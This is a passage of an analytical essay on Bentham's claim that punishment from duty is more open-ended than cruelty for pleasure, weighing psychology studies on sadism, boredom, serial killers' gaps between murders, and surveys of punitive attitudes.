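# Why punishment done from duty may not run out the way cruelty for pleasure does

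## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

Some people hurt others because they enjoy watching them suffer. Others do it because they believe the guilty ought to suffer, and they may find the work disagreeable. Philosophers, psychologists and historians have long studied both motives. Cruelty for pleasure may seem the more worrying of the two, since most societies condemn it but build courts and prisons to punish wrongdoers and pay officials to run them.

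An old line of thought holds that punishment done from duty is more worrying than cruelty done for pleasure. Pleasure in cruelty wears off, and few people feel much of it. But people can carry out a duty without enjoying it. Very many feel that wrongdoers must be punished, and there may be no point at which the punishment is enough. If this is right, the harm people do from duty could keep growing for as long as their power does, even after the harm they do for pleasure levels off.

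The English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham made part of this argument in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). David Althaus and colleagues revived it and added other parts in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026). The full comparison combines claims from several writers, and anyone who wants to test it must first define its terms carefully.

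### Cruelty, revenge and punishment

A guard who locks a man in an unheated cell for a winter night might have any of three motives, and the prisoner would be equally cold in each case. If the guard does it because he likes to hear the man's teeth chatter, his motive is *sadism*, taking pleasure in another's suffering, whether or not one thinks the victim deserves it. If the prisoner once robbed the guard's brother and the guard wants to get even, his motive is *revenge*, harming someone in return for a wrong done to oneself or someone close. Or the guard may never have met the prisoner or anyone he robbed, and would rather be at home in bed, but he locks the man up because he has heard that he is a thief and believes that thieves ought to suffer. That is *moralized punishment*, making wrongdoers suffer because one believes it is right or required, not because one enjoys it.

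*Retributivism* is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that giving them what they deserve is good in itself. Not every dutiful guard holds it. A guard who wants to deter other thieves would see no point in the cold night if he learned that nobody outside would ever hear of it. A retributivist would still see a point, because he thinks the thief's suffering has value even if it affects no one else.

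Real guards have mixed motives, and one who acts from duty may also feel some satisfaction. He counts as acting from duty because he would carry on if the satisfaction went away.

Jim Buhler (2025), in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, defines sadism widely enough to include retribution. He is writing about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Among the factors that affect them, he lists the relative power of sadism and of other preferences that lead to the same outcomes. A wide definition suits that list, because a victim is no better off when the tormentor acts on principle. Comparing enjoyment with duty requires a narrower one. The wide definition counts both a guard who enjoys a prisoner's suffering and a guard who punishes reluctantly, from duty, as sadists, so it can't be used to ask which of them will stop sooner.

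### How a desire comes to an end

*Satiation* is the weakening of a desire as one feeds it, as when a hungry man wants his dinner less with every mouthful. People who say that the cruel get bored have this in mind. *Completion* is the end of a desire when one has got what one wanted. If a man owes a hundred pounds, his wish to be clear of the debt does not weaken as he pays, but it ends when he has paid the last pound. A desire shows *diminishing returns* when further resources add less and less. A man who wants to be rich may never feel that he has enough, but his second million means less to him than his first, and he will give up fewer weekends for it.

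The argument goes wrong if satiation is confused with completion. Satiation is often temporary. Someone who eats his fill at noon is hungry again by evening, so satiation limits how much he eats at one sitting but has little effect on how much he eats in a lifetime. If cruelty works like hunger, a sadist who is bored on Monday may be keen again by Friday, and only a pleasure that fades for good would limit the total cruelty. Completion does limit the total, because a paid debt stays paid. But this holds only if the goal stays fixed, since a debtor who borrows faster than he repays never clears his debt.

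Diminishing returns reduce how much a person will sacrifice for the next step, but they need not stop him. Suppose that someone values punishment by the logarithm of the number of culprits punished. Going from 100 culprits to 1,000 is then worth exactly as much to him as going from 10 to 100, though it adds 900 culprits rather than 90. He still prefers more to fewer, but sooner or later money or a quiet life will be worth more to him than the next arrest. If his value were instead *scope-sensitive*, meaning that it treated twice as much of its object as about twice as important, he would have about as much reason to pursue the thousandth culprit as the first.

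### The argument, premise by premise

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The pleasure that people take in cruelty fades as they feed it.
2. Few people take much pleasure in cruelty.
3. A felt duty to punish does not depend on pleasure, so it can persist when the pleasure has gone or was never there.
4. Many people feel such a duty.
5. The object of the duty, the suffering that the guilty still owe, can keep growing.
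6. So the harm that people do from duty can rise with their power, while the harm that they do for pleasure levels off.

The claims about cruelty (1 and 2) and the claims about duty (3 to 5) do not depend on each other. If people never tired of cruelty, or if half of all people enjoyed it, punishment from duty might still be just as open-ended. We would lose the reason for fearing the judge more than the sadist, but we would still have reason to fear the judge.

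The scarcity of sadists limits cruelty that needs many willing participants, but it matters much less when one person has enough power to act alone or enough money to hire people who are indifferent. A widespread sense of duty helps a persecutor more dependably, because a ruler who tells his subjects that the prisoners deserve their treatment can recruit ordinary people instead of having to find the unusual ones who would be cruel for fun.

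Most of the strain falls on the step from a duty without pleasure to a duty without end. If punishers do not need to enjoy themselves, boredom will not stop them. They may still finish. A bailiff takes no pleasure in collecting a debt, and he goes home when he has collected it. The conclusion therefore needs the claim that the object of the duty can keep growing, and a simple product makes that claim more exact:

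total deserved suffering = number of people judged guilty × severity × duration

"Deserved" here means deserved in the punisher's opinion. Suppose a tribunal finds 1,000 people guilty and gives each of them five years of hard labour, and a year of hard labour counts as two units of severity, against one for plain imprisonment. The total punishment is 1,000 × 2 × 5, or 10,000 units. If sentences differ, the total is found by multiplying severity by duration for each convict and adding the results. The scale is arbitrary, but on any scale a duty to inflict this total is open-ended only if the number of the guilty, the severity or the duration has no limit. If all three have a maximum, so does the total, and a punisher with enough power could inflict all of it and stop.

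Punishment done from duty can lack a limit in more than one way. If a sentence is eternal, a single convict is enough to make the total punishment infinite. Punishment also never ends if new names join the list of the guilty as fast as old ones come off, even though the list is finite on any given day. A limit can also be too high to matter. Someone who thinks that most of mankind deserves ten years of torment has a finite task, but the harm he does would rise with his power across any range of power he is likely to reach.

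Even if there is no limit to how much punishment is deserved, there may be a limit to how much is carried out. A punisher who cares less about each additional punishment may believe that ten million people deserve to suffer and still decline to put resources into more than a few thousand trials. So the conclusion is only that the harm *can* rise with power. To show that it *will*, one has to show that punishers care about the total amount of punishment and not just about having done their part.

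### What Bentham was comparing

Bentham's remark on fanaticism is a footnote to chapter XII, paragraph XXXIV. His example is a man who decides to kill heretics, either with his own hands or through the courts, and who will be as much inclined to do it at one time as at another. Bentham writes that "Fanaticism never sleeps: it is never glutted". Philanthropy does not stop the fanatic, because he thinks it a merit to trample on it, and neither does conscience, because fanaticism "has pressed conscience into its service". Bentham concludes that piety, benevolence and honour oppose avarice, lust and vengeance, but that nothing opposes fanaticism.

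In this chapter, on the consequences of harmful acts, Bentham ranks motives by the danger that remains after the act. A robbery hurts the victim, but the neighbours also face the chance that the robber will do it again, and that chance depends on why he did it. The stronger and more constant the motive, he argues, the greater the danger from the same man. The danger from people in general also depends on how widespread the motive is, which he calls its extensiveness. Taking strength, constancy and extensiveness together, he ranks the self-regarding motives as the most dangerous: physical desire, the love of wealth, of ease and of life, and the fear of pain.

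Bentham ranks vengeance lower than greed because it is much less constant, though he makes an exception for mere antipathy. "No man is always in a rage," he writes in another footnote, whereas everybody loves money more or less all the time. A quarrelsome man may do one violent thing and never have another quarrel as bad, and he is unlikely to quarrel with more than a few people at once. Religion is a less widespread motive for doing harm than greed, though in a particular state it may be just as universal. It is often as strong as vengeance and always steadier, so a harmful act done from religion is more mischievous, in Bentham's sense, than the same act done from ill-will.

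Bentham was asking whether the man will do it again. He does deny satiation when he writes "never glutted", and the whole note supports the claim that a duty does not depend on passing feeling. But he does not discuss completion in the note, that is, whether the heretic-hunter would stop once there were no heretics left. His claim about how many people share the motive is also more guarded than the modern argument's.

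Bentham also places vengeance beside avarice and lust, among the appetites that a person's better motives can restrain. This shows that he is contrasting duty with appetite rather than punishment with cruelty. Vengeance makes people suffer for what they have done, so the second contrast would have put it with fanaticism. His later *A Table of the Springs of Action* (1817) makes this plainer by sorting the names of each motive into neutral, approving and disapproving ones. For the motive of religion, "sense of religious duty" is among the neutral names, "piety" is an approving one and "fanaticism" a disapproving one. Piety is also among the restraints that the footnote sets against avarice, lust and vengeance, so the fanatic is driven by the same motive that ought to restrain him.

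This reason for fearing duty is separate from satiation, completion and diminishing returns. A desire can also lose to another desire in the same person, as when a greedy man feels ashamed or an angry man feels pity. But when someone punishes because he thinks it right, shame pushes him to continue. Bentham surely overstates the point when he says that fanaticism has *nothing* to oppose it, since fear and expense can still restrain a fanatic, and he may pity someone he believes he should punish. Still, duty does seem to meet less resistance from other motives than cruelty does, and that difference would remain even if cruelty lasted as long as duty.

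Bentham's fanatic need not want suffering for its own sake. In a footnote to chapter XVII, Bentham reconstructs the reasoning of Louis XIV of France, who used force to convert heretics. The king sees his people about to plunge into an abyss of fire and believes he should save them. Bentham writes that Louis started from "pure sympathy and loving-kindness" and built on it all the misery that the most determined malevolence could have devised. On this account, Louis thought of the heretic's pain as a rescue, whereas a retributivist thinks the heretic deserves it. Moralized punishment is one case of what Bentham feared, and he gives no special reason in the footnote to single it out.

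Bentham is an unreliable source for the claim that cruelty fades. In chapter X he says that the pleasure of malice or cruelty "may be faint; it may be short", but he raises this only as a possibility, while arguing that no pleasure is bad in itself. In chapter XI he adds that time weakens ill-will and related motives. But in the same chapter he compares Augustus, who killed to protect himself, with Muley Mahomet, an emperor of Morocco who was reputed to kill people for sport. Bentham thinks that only some people had to fear Augustus, in some circumstances, while Muley Mahomet was a danger to everyone at all times.

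### The revival

Althaus and his co-authors write about *ideological fanaticism*, which they define by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including violence. They open a passage on insatiable moral desires with a shortened version of Bentham's footnote. Most people, they say, settle for a good enough result and are happy to trade, while fanatics are more likely to maximize. For fanatics, they suggest, "perhaps no victory is total enough, no punishment severe enough". They add that moral preferences in general seem more scope-sensitive than selfish ones. This difference between satiable and insatiable preferences matters once power is involved.

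They think most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive, but that ordinary retributive attitudes are usually "limited in scope". Ordinary people want to punish a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers, and they do not endorse truly extreme or permanent suffering. This limits the number, severity and duration in the product above. Fanaticism could remove those limits, because fanatics often regard a far larger share of humanity as guilty, sometimes everyone who disagrees with them, and often see their enemies as beyond redemption and deserving of longer and more intense pain.

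*Fanatical retributivism* is the view that very many people are guilty and deserve extreme or endless suffering. Althaus and colleagues support their worry about it with a survey in which a minority of respondents in each of six countries endorsed eternal punishment. They think advanced AI could let fanatics inflict such punishment on an unprecedented scale, potentially forever, with relatively few resources.

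That supports, with hedges, the claims that many people feel the duty, that its object can grow, and that the harm could then rise with power. The first claim doesn't establish the other two, because many retributivists hold the bounded version of the duty but fewer hold the unbounded one. The argument still needs to explain how mild retributivists become fanatical, or why they would stand by while fanatics act. The essay's historical cases make both look possible but don't show that either is likely. Treating the popularity of the mild view as evidence for the reach of the extreme one would overrate the argument.

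The essay is firmer on the independence of duty from pleasure. It distinguishes fanatics from malevolent people, a term it uses for people with elevated levels of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism. According to the essay, not all fanatics have high levels of these traits, and many do horrific things out of sincere moral conviction. Many are also willing to die for their cause, which self-centred people generally are not. The two groups overlap in practice, because the leaders of fanatical movements almost always showed these traits strongly, and the traits make people more open to fanaticism.

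Althaus and colleagues call both sadists and fanatics extremely dangerous, and they describe both as unusual in often valuing the suffering of others for its own sake. Their account therefore does not set sadists apart by rarity or make cruelty the more limited motive. Althaus came nearer to a ranking in an earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. He finds fanatics, who may believe that it is morally good to inflict suffering on wrongdoers, "perhaps even more worrisome" than sadists, who enjoy inflicting it. His reason is that "wrongdoers" may mean everyone who does not share the ideology, which is most humans. He does not argue from the sadist's boredom. C. S. Lewis says plainly that people tire of cruelty but not of acting on conscience, in an attack on those who punish in order to cure.

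## Does the pleasure of cruelty wear off?

The argument's first premise is that the pleasure of cruelty fades as people indulge it. This limits the total harm only if the pleasure fades permanently and people who enjoy cruelty less also practise it less. It is not obvious that they do, since a heavy drinker may get little pleasure from his tenth glass and still pour an eleventh.

The psychologist David Chester writes in *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?*, an essay for the International Society for Research on Aggression, that later research has discredited Freud's theory that aggression builds up like pressure and needs an outlet. That theory would have made it easy to defend the idea that the pleasure of cruelty wears off, because it implied that each cruel act would leave a person calmer for a while. Chester and a colleague scanned people's brains while they retaliated against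 someone who had repeatedly provoked them, and found that the aggression was accompanied by activity in the brain's reward circuits. Chester compares the pleasure to that of eating chocolate. Retaliation is closer to revenge than to sadism, so the scans are only indirect evidence about cruelty.

### During the act and just after it

*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) measured how people felt when they hurt someone, in eight studies with a total of 2,255 participants. Chester writes in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that participants in several studies chose how loudly and for how long to play harsh noise into another person's headphones. In another study, they decided how much hot sauce to give someone who hated spicy food. They also filled in questionnaires about their liking for cruelty, rating their agreement with statements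 such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment".

People who scored higher on sadism were more aggressive, even after the researchers controlled for psychopathy, narcissism and impulsivity. They were often as aggressive toward innocent people as toward people who had insulted or rejected them, so revenge does not explain their aggression. They also reported more pleasure during it. In one study, the researchers told half the participants that the noise they had inflicted had given the other person a painful migraine, and told the other half that it had been only a little annoying. The sadistic participants enjoyed themselves more than the others if they believed they had caused a migraine, but less than the others if they thought they had done no real harm. This result would matter to a sadist who had a machine do the harm and never saw the victim.

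Soon afterwards, the sadistic participants reported no lingering pleasure and rated themselves higher on negative feelings such as sadness and anger. The pleasure of a single cruel act therefore seems to wear off, at least in a laboratory and by people's own account of their moods.

Someone who feels sad and angry after hurting a stranger might learn to leave strangers alone. Chester suspects that sadists might instead look for another victim, much as a dependent drinker may treat a hangover with another drink. A mood rating taken soon after one act can't confirm this conjecture, because it doesn't measure what the person does next.

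The low may also have a cause other than the end of the excitement. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* deals with everyday sadism, a milder, non-clinical form that psychologists measure by questionnaire in the general population. Players who scored higher on it reported less negative mood after a violent game, but there was no such link after a non-violent game. A violent game offers excitement without a real victim. If sadists feel worse only when they have hurt a real person, some of the low could be remorse, which is more likely to make them stop than a drop in excitement is.

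### Working for the chance to hurt someone

People's efforts to get a pleasure are a better guide to how much they want it than their mood afterwards. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) told students that they were studying tolerance for challenging jobs and let them choose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. The bugs were live woodlice named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and the killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. A hidden barrier kept the woodlice away from the blades.

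Of the 71 students, 27 per cent chose to kill the bugs, 27 per cent to help kill them, 34 per cent the toilets and 13 per cent the ice water. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on sadism had roughly twice the odds of choosing to kill, with gender, fear of bugs and other dark traits held constant. The result is somewhat fragile, since it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers did not control for gender and fear of bugs.

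Among the highly sadistic students, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had picked another job. Students who killed more bugs also reported more pleasure than those who killed fewer. This is weak evidence against satiation, because no one could kill more than three bugs, and students were free to stop after one, so those who liked the first killing may have been the ones who carried on. The researchers would have had to ask after each bug to find out whether later killings were as enjoyable as the first.

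In a second experiment, 71 other students played a reaction-speed game against an opponent supposedly in another room. Before each round, both players set the strength of the noise blast they could deliver to the other if they won. The opponent always set it at zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for. Among students who could deliver the blast as soon as they won, sadism, psychopathy and narcissism were each associated with stronger blasts, but only the sadistic students tended to turn the noise up once it was clear that the opponent would not fight back.

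The remaining 39 students had to earn each blast by counting how often a given letter appeared in several paragraphs of nonsense text. They could skip the counting whenever they liked, but then they gave up the blast. Of the dark traits, only sadism was associated with doing this tedious work more often. Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists will work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. The evidence for "only" is thin, because the link with sadism fell short of the usual standard of significance when the researchers analyzed all the traits together (p = 0.08, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

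Some people will apparently put up with boredom for the chance to be cruel. Measuring how much people will accept or give up for cruelty could properly test whether the pleasure wears off. *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* (2025) offered participants points for approaching unpleasant images, and people who enjoy watching violence approached them for fewer points than others did. If their enjoyment were wearing off, they should want more points for the fiftieth image than for the first.

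### How repetition might change the pleasure

Baumeister and Campbell (1999), in *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, suggested that sadism might follow an opponent process. The idea comes from the psychologist Richard Solomon, who used it in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (1980) to explain why people come to enjoy painful things and lose their pleasure in pleasant ones.

According to the theory, an event sets off a first reaction, such as a novice parachutist's terror. The body then produces an opposite reaction, which pulls mood back towards its resting level. While the event lasts, the person feels the difference between the two. When it ends, the first reaction stops almost at once but the opposite one lingers, so the parachutist is elated when he lands. With repetition the opposite reaction grows stronger, so the jump frightens him less and he is more elated afterwards.

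Most people feel distress at first when they hurt someone innocent, so the opposite reaction is pleasant. The table gives an example with invented numbers, on a scale where zero is the person's ordinary mood.

| Act | First reaction (distress) | Opposite reaction (pleasure) | Feeling during the act | Feeling just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −10 | +2 | −8 | +2 |
| 10th | −10 | +6 | −4 | +6 |
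| 50th | −10 | +9 | −1 | +9 |

The first time, this person feels dreadful and then slightly relieved. By the fiftieth act, he hardly minds what he is doing and feels very good afterwards. In Baumeister and Campbell's version, the distress also weakens. If it had shrunk to −6 by the fiftieth act, he would feel +3 even during the act. Either way, he comes to enjoy cruelty by practising it, which is the opposite of the premise.

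Some people enjoy cruelty from the start. In March 2025 the psychology news site PsyPost reported on a study which found that people high in coldheartedness, the emotionally detached side of psychopathy, were the most likely to enjoy it. For someone who starts with pleasure, the signs in the table are reversed. His first act feels like +8 and leaves him at −2, matching the pleasure and then low mood that Chester and his colleagues found. His fiftieth feels like +1 and leaves him at −9.

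The premise is true, since the pleasure has worn off, but it doesn't follow that he will do less harm. To feel +8 again, against an opposite reaction of −9, he would need a first reaction of +17, which would presumably take a crueller act. Even if he has given up on pleasure, another act would briefly lift him out of the low. He might also decide that a moment at +1 is not worth an evening at −9, and stop. People do give up drink for reasons like this, though many don't. The theory explains why he is tempted but doesn't predict whether he will act again.

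Research on men who fought in civil wars fits the first version of the model, in which distress gives way to pleasure. *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity* (Hecker, Hermenau and colleagues, 2013) cites reports by former fighters, many of them once child soldiers, that violence frightened them at first but excited them after much repetition. The researchers interviewed 105 men who had volunteered for armed groups in the eastern Congo. The more kinds of violence a man had committed, the higher he tended to score on a scale of *appetitive aggression*, the enjoyment of violence for its own sake. The scale includes a question about whether the man wanted to be "crueller and crueller" once he was used to being cruel.

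Köbach, Nandi and colleagues (2015), in *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, found the same link among 367 former fighters in Burundi, who had left their armed groups an average of five and a half years earlier. The number of kinds of violence a man had committed predicted his enjoyment of it better than the number of kinds of traumatic event he had witnessed or suffered. If the pleasure of violence simply wore off, the men who had committed the most should have enjoyed it least. But the men who enjoyed it most may have sought it out. Both teams also counted the kinds of violence, not the number of acts, so a man who had killed fifty times could score the same as one who had killed once.

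*Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review of research, describes a small study in which experimenters told some participants to begin by grinding one bug and others to begin by grinding five. Those told to begin with five had the more favourable change in their feelings. The experimenters chose the number, so a prior taste for killing can't explain the difference. But grinding five bugs is very different from years of cruelty, and the effect could fade with more repetition.

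The most direct test so far is *Aggression's Longitudinal Links With Forecasted (and Felt) Aggressive Pleasure* (2026), which followed 469 undergraduates over three rounds. In each round, they predicted how pleasant an aggressive act would feel, committed one, and then reported how it had felt. The better it felt in one round, the more aggressive they were in the next, so the satisfaction evidently did not last long. Students whose pleasure grew over the three rounds also tended to grow more aggressive.

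That last result slightly supports the premise, because it implies that students whose pleasure grew by less, or shrank, tended to be less aggressive. So the assumption that people do less harm when they enjoy it less may hold for ordinary people, even if it fails for someone trying to regain an old thrill. The result does not support the claim that pleasure usually shrinks.

*Affective Prediction Errors in Persistence and Escalation of Aggression* (2024) describes five online experiments with 4,607 people, who often persisted with an action or went further when it had felt better than they expected, especially if it was aggressive. This suggests another possible limit on cruelty. Once a person knows exactly how good it feels, the pleasure is no longer a surprise, and this push towards more cruelty should weaken. But the surprise did not always explain more of people's behaviour than the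 pleasure did, and the pleasure could remain when the surprise had gone.

### Bored with cruelty, or cruel from boredom

Boredom is the simplest reason to think that cruelty limits itself, but psychologists who study boredom and sadism have mostly found it at the start of cruelty. People tire of most amusements, and a man who has pulled the wings off a hundred flies may well look for something else to do. However, Baumeister and Campbell listed seeking thrills to escape boredom as one of the attractions of violence, separate from sadism. They added that many people who act from this motive do not intend the harm they cause.

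Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, proposed that boredom helps to produce sadism. They ran nine studies, looking for a correlation between the two in everyday settings in some and making people bored on purpose in others. Medical Xpress (2022) describes two experiments in which online volunteers could either give another participant more money or take some away. Volunteers who were more bored were more likely to take money away. When the researchers left people no other way to relieve their boredom, it made even those who scored low on sadism behave more sadistically.

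The studies outside the laboratory covered the internet, the military and child care. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers accept that these studies can't show that boredom causes cruelty, and rely on the experiments for that. Their later study in schools, *I enjoy hurting my classmates* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2023), used reports from 1,038 pupils aged 10 to 18 about themselves and each other. Pupils who were bored more often at school were more likely to hurt others for pleasure, with a correlation of 0.36. This can't show that boredom causes cruelty either, because pupils who like hurting people may find lessons dull for other reasons.

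All of this concerns boredom with something else, such as a tedious video, a lesson or a night shift, whereas the premise concerns boredom with cruelty itself. The two could be connected, because Pfattheicher and colleagues found that the search for excitement and novelty accounted for the effect of boredom, and a cruel act loses its novelty when someone repeats it. A guard who torments prisoners because his shift is dull may stop when the tormenting becomes as dull as the shift. This is the best support for the premise from psychology, but the guard may equally well invent a new torment, particularly if he has nothing else to do there. Boredom with one kind of cruelty ends cruelty only when the person has something more interesting to do.

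### The gaps between murders

Experiments last an hour, or a few sessions at most. The longest records of repeated violence by individuals are those of serial killers. They are an imperfect sample of sadists, because some kill for money or revenge, but the dates of their crimes give a rough idea of whether an appetite for violence returns, and how soon.

The FBI coined the term "emotional cool-off period" for the time between a serial killer's murders, when the killer goes back to everyday life. The term suggests that each murder satisfies an appetite for a while. According to *After a storm comes a calm* (2021), researchers use the idea constantly, although nobody has firmly defined it or tested it.

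Simkin and Roychowdhury (2012), in *Stochastic modeling of a serial killer*, found that a new murder generally becomes less likely as time passes since the last one. If the appetite recovered like hunger, a new murder would be unlikely at first and become more likely each day. They modelled the killer's state of excitement as a quantity that drifts up and down at random, and assumed that he kills when it has stayed above a threshold for some time. In their model, the chance of a new murder on the *n*th day after the last is about 1/(2*n*), or 5 per cent on the tenth day and half of one per cent on the hundredth. This roughly matched the record of one man who had killed for twelve years. He was more likely than usual to kill again soon after a murder, and less likely than usual after a long gap.

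The model includes a "sedative effect", by which each murder brings the excitement back down to the threshold. The two researchers added this effect as an assumption, because without it their imaginary killer would have spent half his time in a murderous state. They did not observe it in anyone, so it is not evidence of satiation.

In *Statistical study of time intervals between murders for serial killers*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2018) used many more cases than in their earlier work, collecting 2,837 gaps between the murders of 1,012 American offenders. Nearly half of the gaps were no longer than 64 days, about one in six was longer than 1,024 days, and the longest was over 46 years. Pauses are common, but they do not look like the effect of a regular appetite, because the gaps do not cluster around any one length, as they would if the appetite took a fixed time to return.

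Other things, including fear, can lengthen the pause between killings. *Cooling-off periods and serial homicide*, a close study of two offenders, suggests that fantasy, souvenirs of the crimes and letters to the public may have suppressed the urge for a time, perhaps as substitutes for killing. A criminal profiler told Discover Magazine that one well-known killer stopped for a while whenever he thought the police were close.

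None of these pauses is a decline over a lifetime. Simkin and Roychowdhury pooled the gaps of all their offenders without checking whether each man's gaps grew longer over time. Any such collection is also biased, because it includes a gap only if another murder ends it. A man who killed three times, lost interest and lived quietly for thirty years contributes two gaps but not the thirty years. If cruelty did wear off for good in some people, these data would not show it.

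The length of killers' careers is weak evidence on whether the pleasure of cruelty wears off. In *Homicide and Criminal Careers*, Campedelli and D'Orsogna studied 2,888 repeat killers in the United States. Half had careers of three years or less, counting killings within a single calendar year as a one-year career, and about a quarter went on for ten years or more. But the sample includes only offenders stopped by death or long imprisonment, so a short career may mean only that the police were quick. Careers that began in the 1960s lasted 12.6 years on average, compared with 5.6 years for those that began in the 1990s. This is partly because the later group had fewer years in which to kill before the records end in 2022. The researchers also point to better policing, forensic science and surveillance. It seems less likely that murderers began to get bored sooner.

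In the same chapter, Campedelli and D'Orsogna cite evidence against the prediction that the doses get stronger. Earlier research found that repeat killers grow more specialized in their methods and victims without becoming more violent. The fifty-act table may therefore be right that the taste grows but wrong that the violence escalates, or these men may have started at the top of the scale.

Violence does decline with age. Discover Magazine reports that most serial murderers eventually stop, and that sexual murderers slow down once they reach 50. Its explanation is that such crimes become physically harder with age, which would not stop a man with guards to carry out his orders. No study here has found people who could have gone on being cruel safely and without effort, but gave it up because they had had enough. The evidence for a pause after the act is much stronger than the evidence for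 a decline over a lifetime, and a pause does little to limit the total amount of cruelty. If cruelty for pleasure is the more limited danger, the main reason must be that so few people want it.

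## How many people enjoy cruelty, and how many want the guilty to suffer?

People enjoy the suffering of others to every degree, from the man who replays a video of a stranger falling off a bicycle to the man who tortures prisoners. Psychologists call such a trait continuous. To count sadists, a researcher must first decide how much enjoyment qualifies, just as anyone counting the tall people in France must first choose a minimum height.

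The wish to see wrongdoers suffer also varies in degree. Sadists would therefore look rare and punishers common if we counted only torturers as sadists but counted everyone who has ever wanted a queue-jumper told off as a punisher. A fair comparison matches cruelty and punishment of similar severity.

### Where the line falls

The share of people counted as sadists can vary more than tenfold with the measure and cut-off used. *Assessing Sexual Sadism in Sexual Homicide Offenders* compared seven measures of sexual sadism, which is sexual pleasure in another's pain, in the same 297 offenders. Psychiatrists and psychologists had diagnosed it in 3.7 per cent of them. When the offenders were diagnosed for research, 18.2 per cent had probable or definite sadism, or 31.3 per cent with possible cases included. On one scale, 28.6 per cent met a cut-off of five points and 44.4 per cent met a cut-off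 of four, so lowering the cut-off by one point classified 47 more offenders as sadists.

The same thing happens with people who have killed nobody. In *What's God Got to Do With It?*, a study of about 500 students and online volunteers, 61.5 per cent reported some arousal at sadistic scenarios. For 10.5 per cent, the interest in sadism was at least as strong as their ordinary sexual interest, and 4.3 per cent were also distressed about it. Even the smallest figure is a poor guide to how common cruelty is, because someone who likes a sadistic fantasy may not want anyone to suffer against their will.

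Psychiatry has no current diagnosis for people who enjoy cruelty outside sex. The American diagnostic manual listed sadistic personality disorder in an appendix in the late 1980s, but according to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, later editions dropped it because it was not distinct enough from antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. The closest condition with a clinical estimate of how common it is is psychopathy. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark personality traits, cites a meta-analysis that found psychopathy in 4.5 per cent of adults across all measures, but in only 1.2 per cent with a checklist that weighs crime heavily. However, psychopathy is mainly a lack of feeling for others, and someone can be indifferent to other people's pain without enjoying it.

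The review of sadism and personality disorders estimates that 2 to 5 per cent of people have sexual sadism and about 7 per cent of students have everyday sadism. The true figure for everyday sadism may be higher, according to the review, because few people like to admit that they enjoy hurting others.

Single questions produce much higher figures. *What is malevolence?* reports the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries to a questionnaire on dark traits. Nearly 17 per cent agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them, and 6.4 per cent agreed strongly. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked got two. Nearly 12 per cent denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable.

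The essay treats the item about suffering as the one most relevant to sadism, but the item doesn't mention pleasure. The mother of a murdered child might agree with it because she wants revenge, or because she thinks the murderer deserves to suffer. Either way, she would count towards the 17 per cent, as would a sadist who agreed. So the figure may include many of the punishers that the argument is meant to compare with sadists.

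People who give dark answers throughout a test are much rarer. On a public website where more than two million people have taken tests of this kind, only about 3 per cent scored as high as someone who gives a dark answer to every question. The tests measure callousness, spite and manipulation as well as sadism, and the website's visitors are not a random sample. Still, the result shows that the share can be much smaller when researchers look for consistently dark answers.

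### Sadists among people who do harm

Sadists could be rare in the population but common among torturers. The psychologist Roy Baumeister considers this possibility in his book *Evil: Inside Human Violence and Cruelty*. He names four causes of evil: using harm as a means to an end, idealism, wounded pride and sadism. According to *Unmasking Malevolence*, a review of the book, he concludes that some people do enjoy cruelty, but that the pleasure is uncommon, develops slowly and explains "only a minority of evil".

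"A minority" is vague, and Baumeister found the evidence inconsistent. He points out that people who laugh while hurting someone are often trying to cope with their own distress. Victims may mistake the laughter for enjoyment. Perpetrators seldom admit to enjoying what they did, and they have an obvious reason not to. In a study he describes, people read a story in the role of either the victim or the perpetrator and retold it from memory, and both groups distorted it about equally. So neither side's accounts give a reliable estimate of the share of sadists.

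Former fighters sometimes admit to taking pleasure in cruelty. Köbach, Schaal and Elbert (2015), in *Combat high or traumatic stress*, interviewed 213 people who were leaving armed groups in the eastern Congo. The 95 who left during a period of intense fighting answered 15 questions about appetitive aggression, including whether it is exciting to make an opponent really suffer. Their average score was about 22 on a scale from 0 (denying everything) to 60 (fully agreeing with everything), and scores varied widely. About two-thirds of the full sample said that an armed group had forced them to join at least once, so not all of them had gone looking for violence. But 93 per cent of the 95 had killed someone, so they had much more experience of violence than most people.

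*Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, goes further and argues that most combatants have felt this pleasure. Both findings make sense if Baumeister is right that people acquire the pleasure gradually. A survey of students in peacetime is then a poor guide to how many people would enjoy cruelty after two years in a militia. An argument about persecution has to account for people who have had a lot of practice at cruelty, and the claim that few people enjoy it is less certain for them.

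### Wanting to punish on an ordinary day

The wish to punish is easier to find. In *Moral punishment in everyday life*, Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues (2018) texted people in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. A short survey each time asked whether they had suffered, seen or heard of an immoral act in the past hour. If they had, they rated from 0 to 6 how far the offender should be punished, how far they wanted to do it themselves, and how far the offender should have to repair the damage. The researchers averaged the three ratings.

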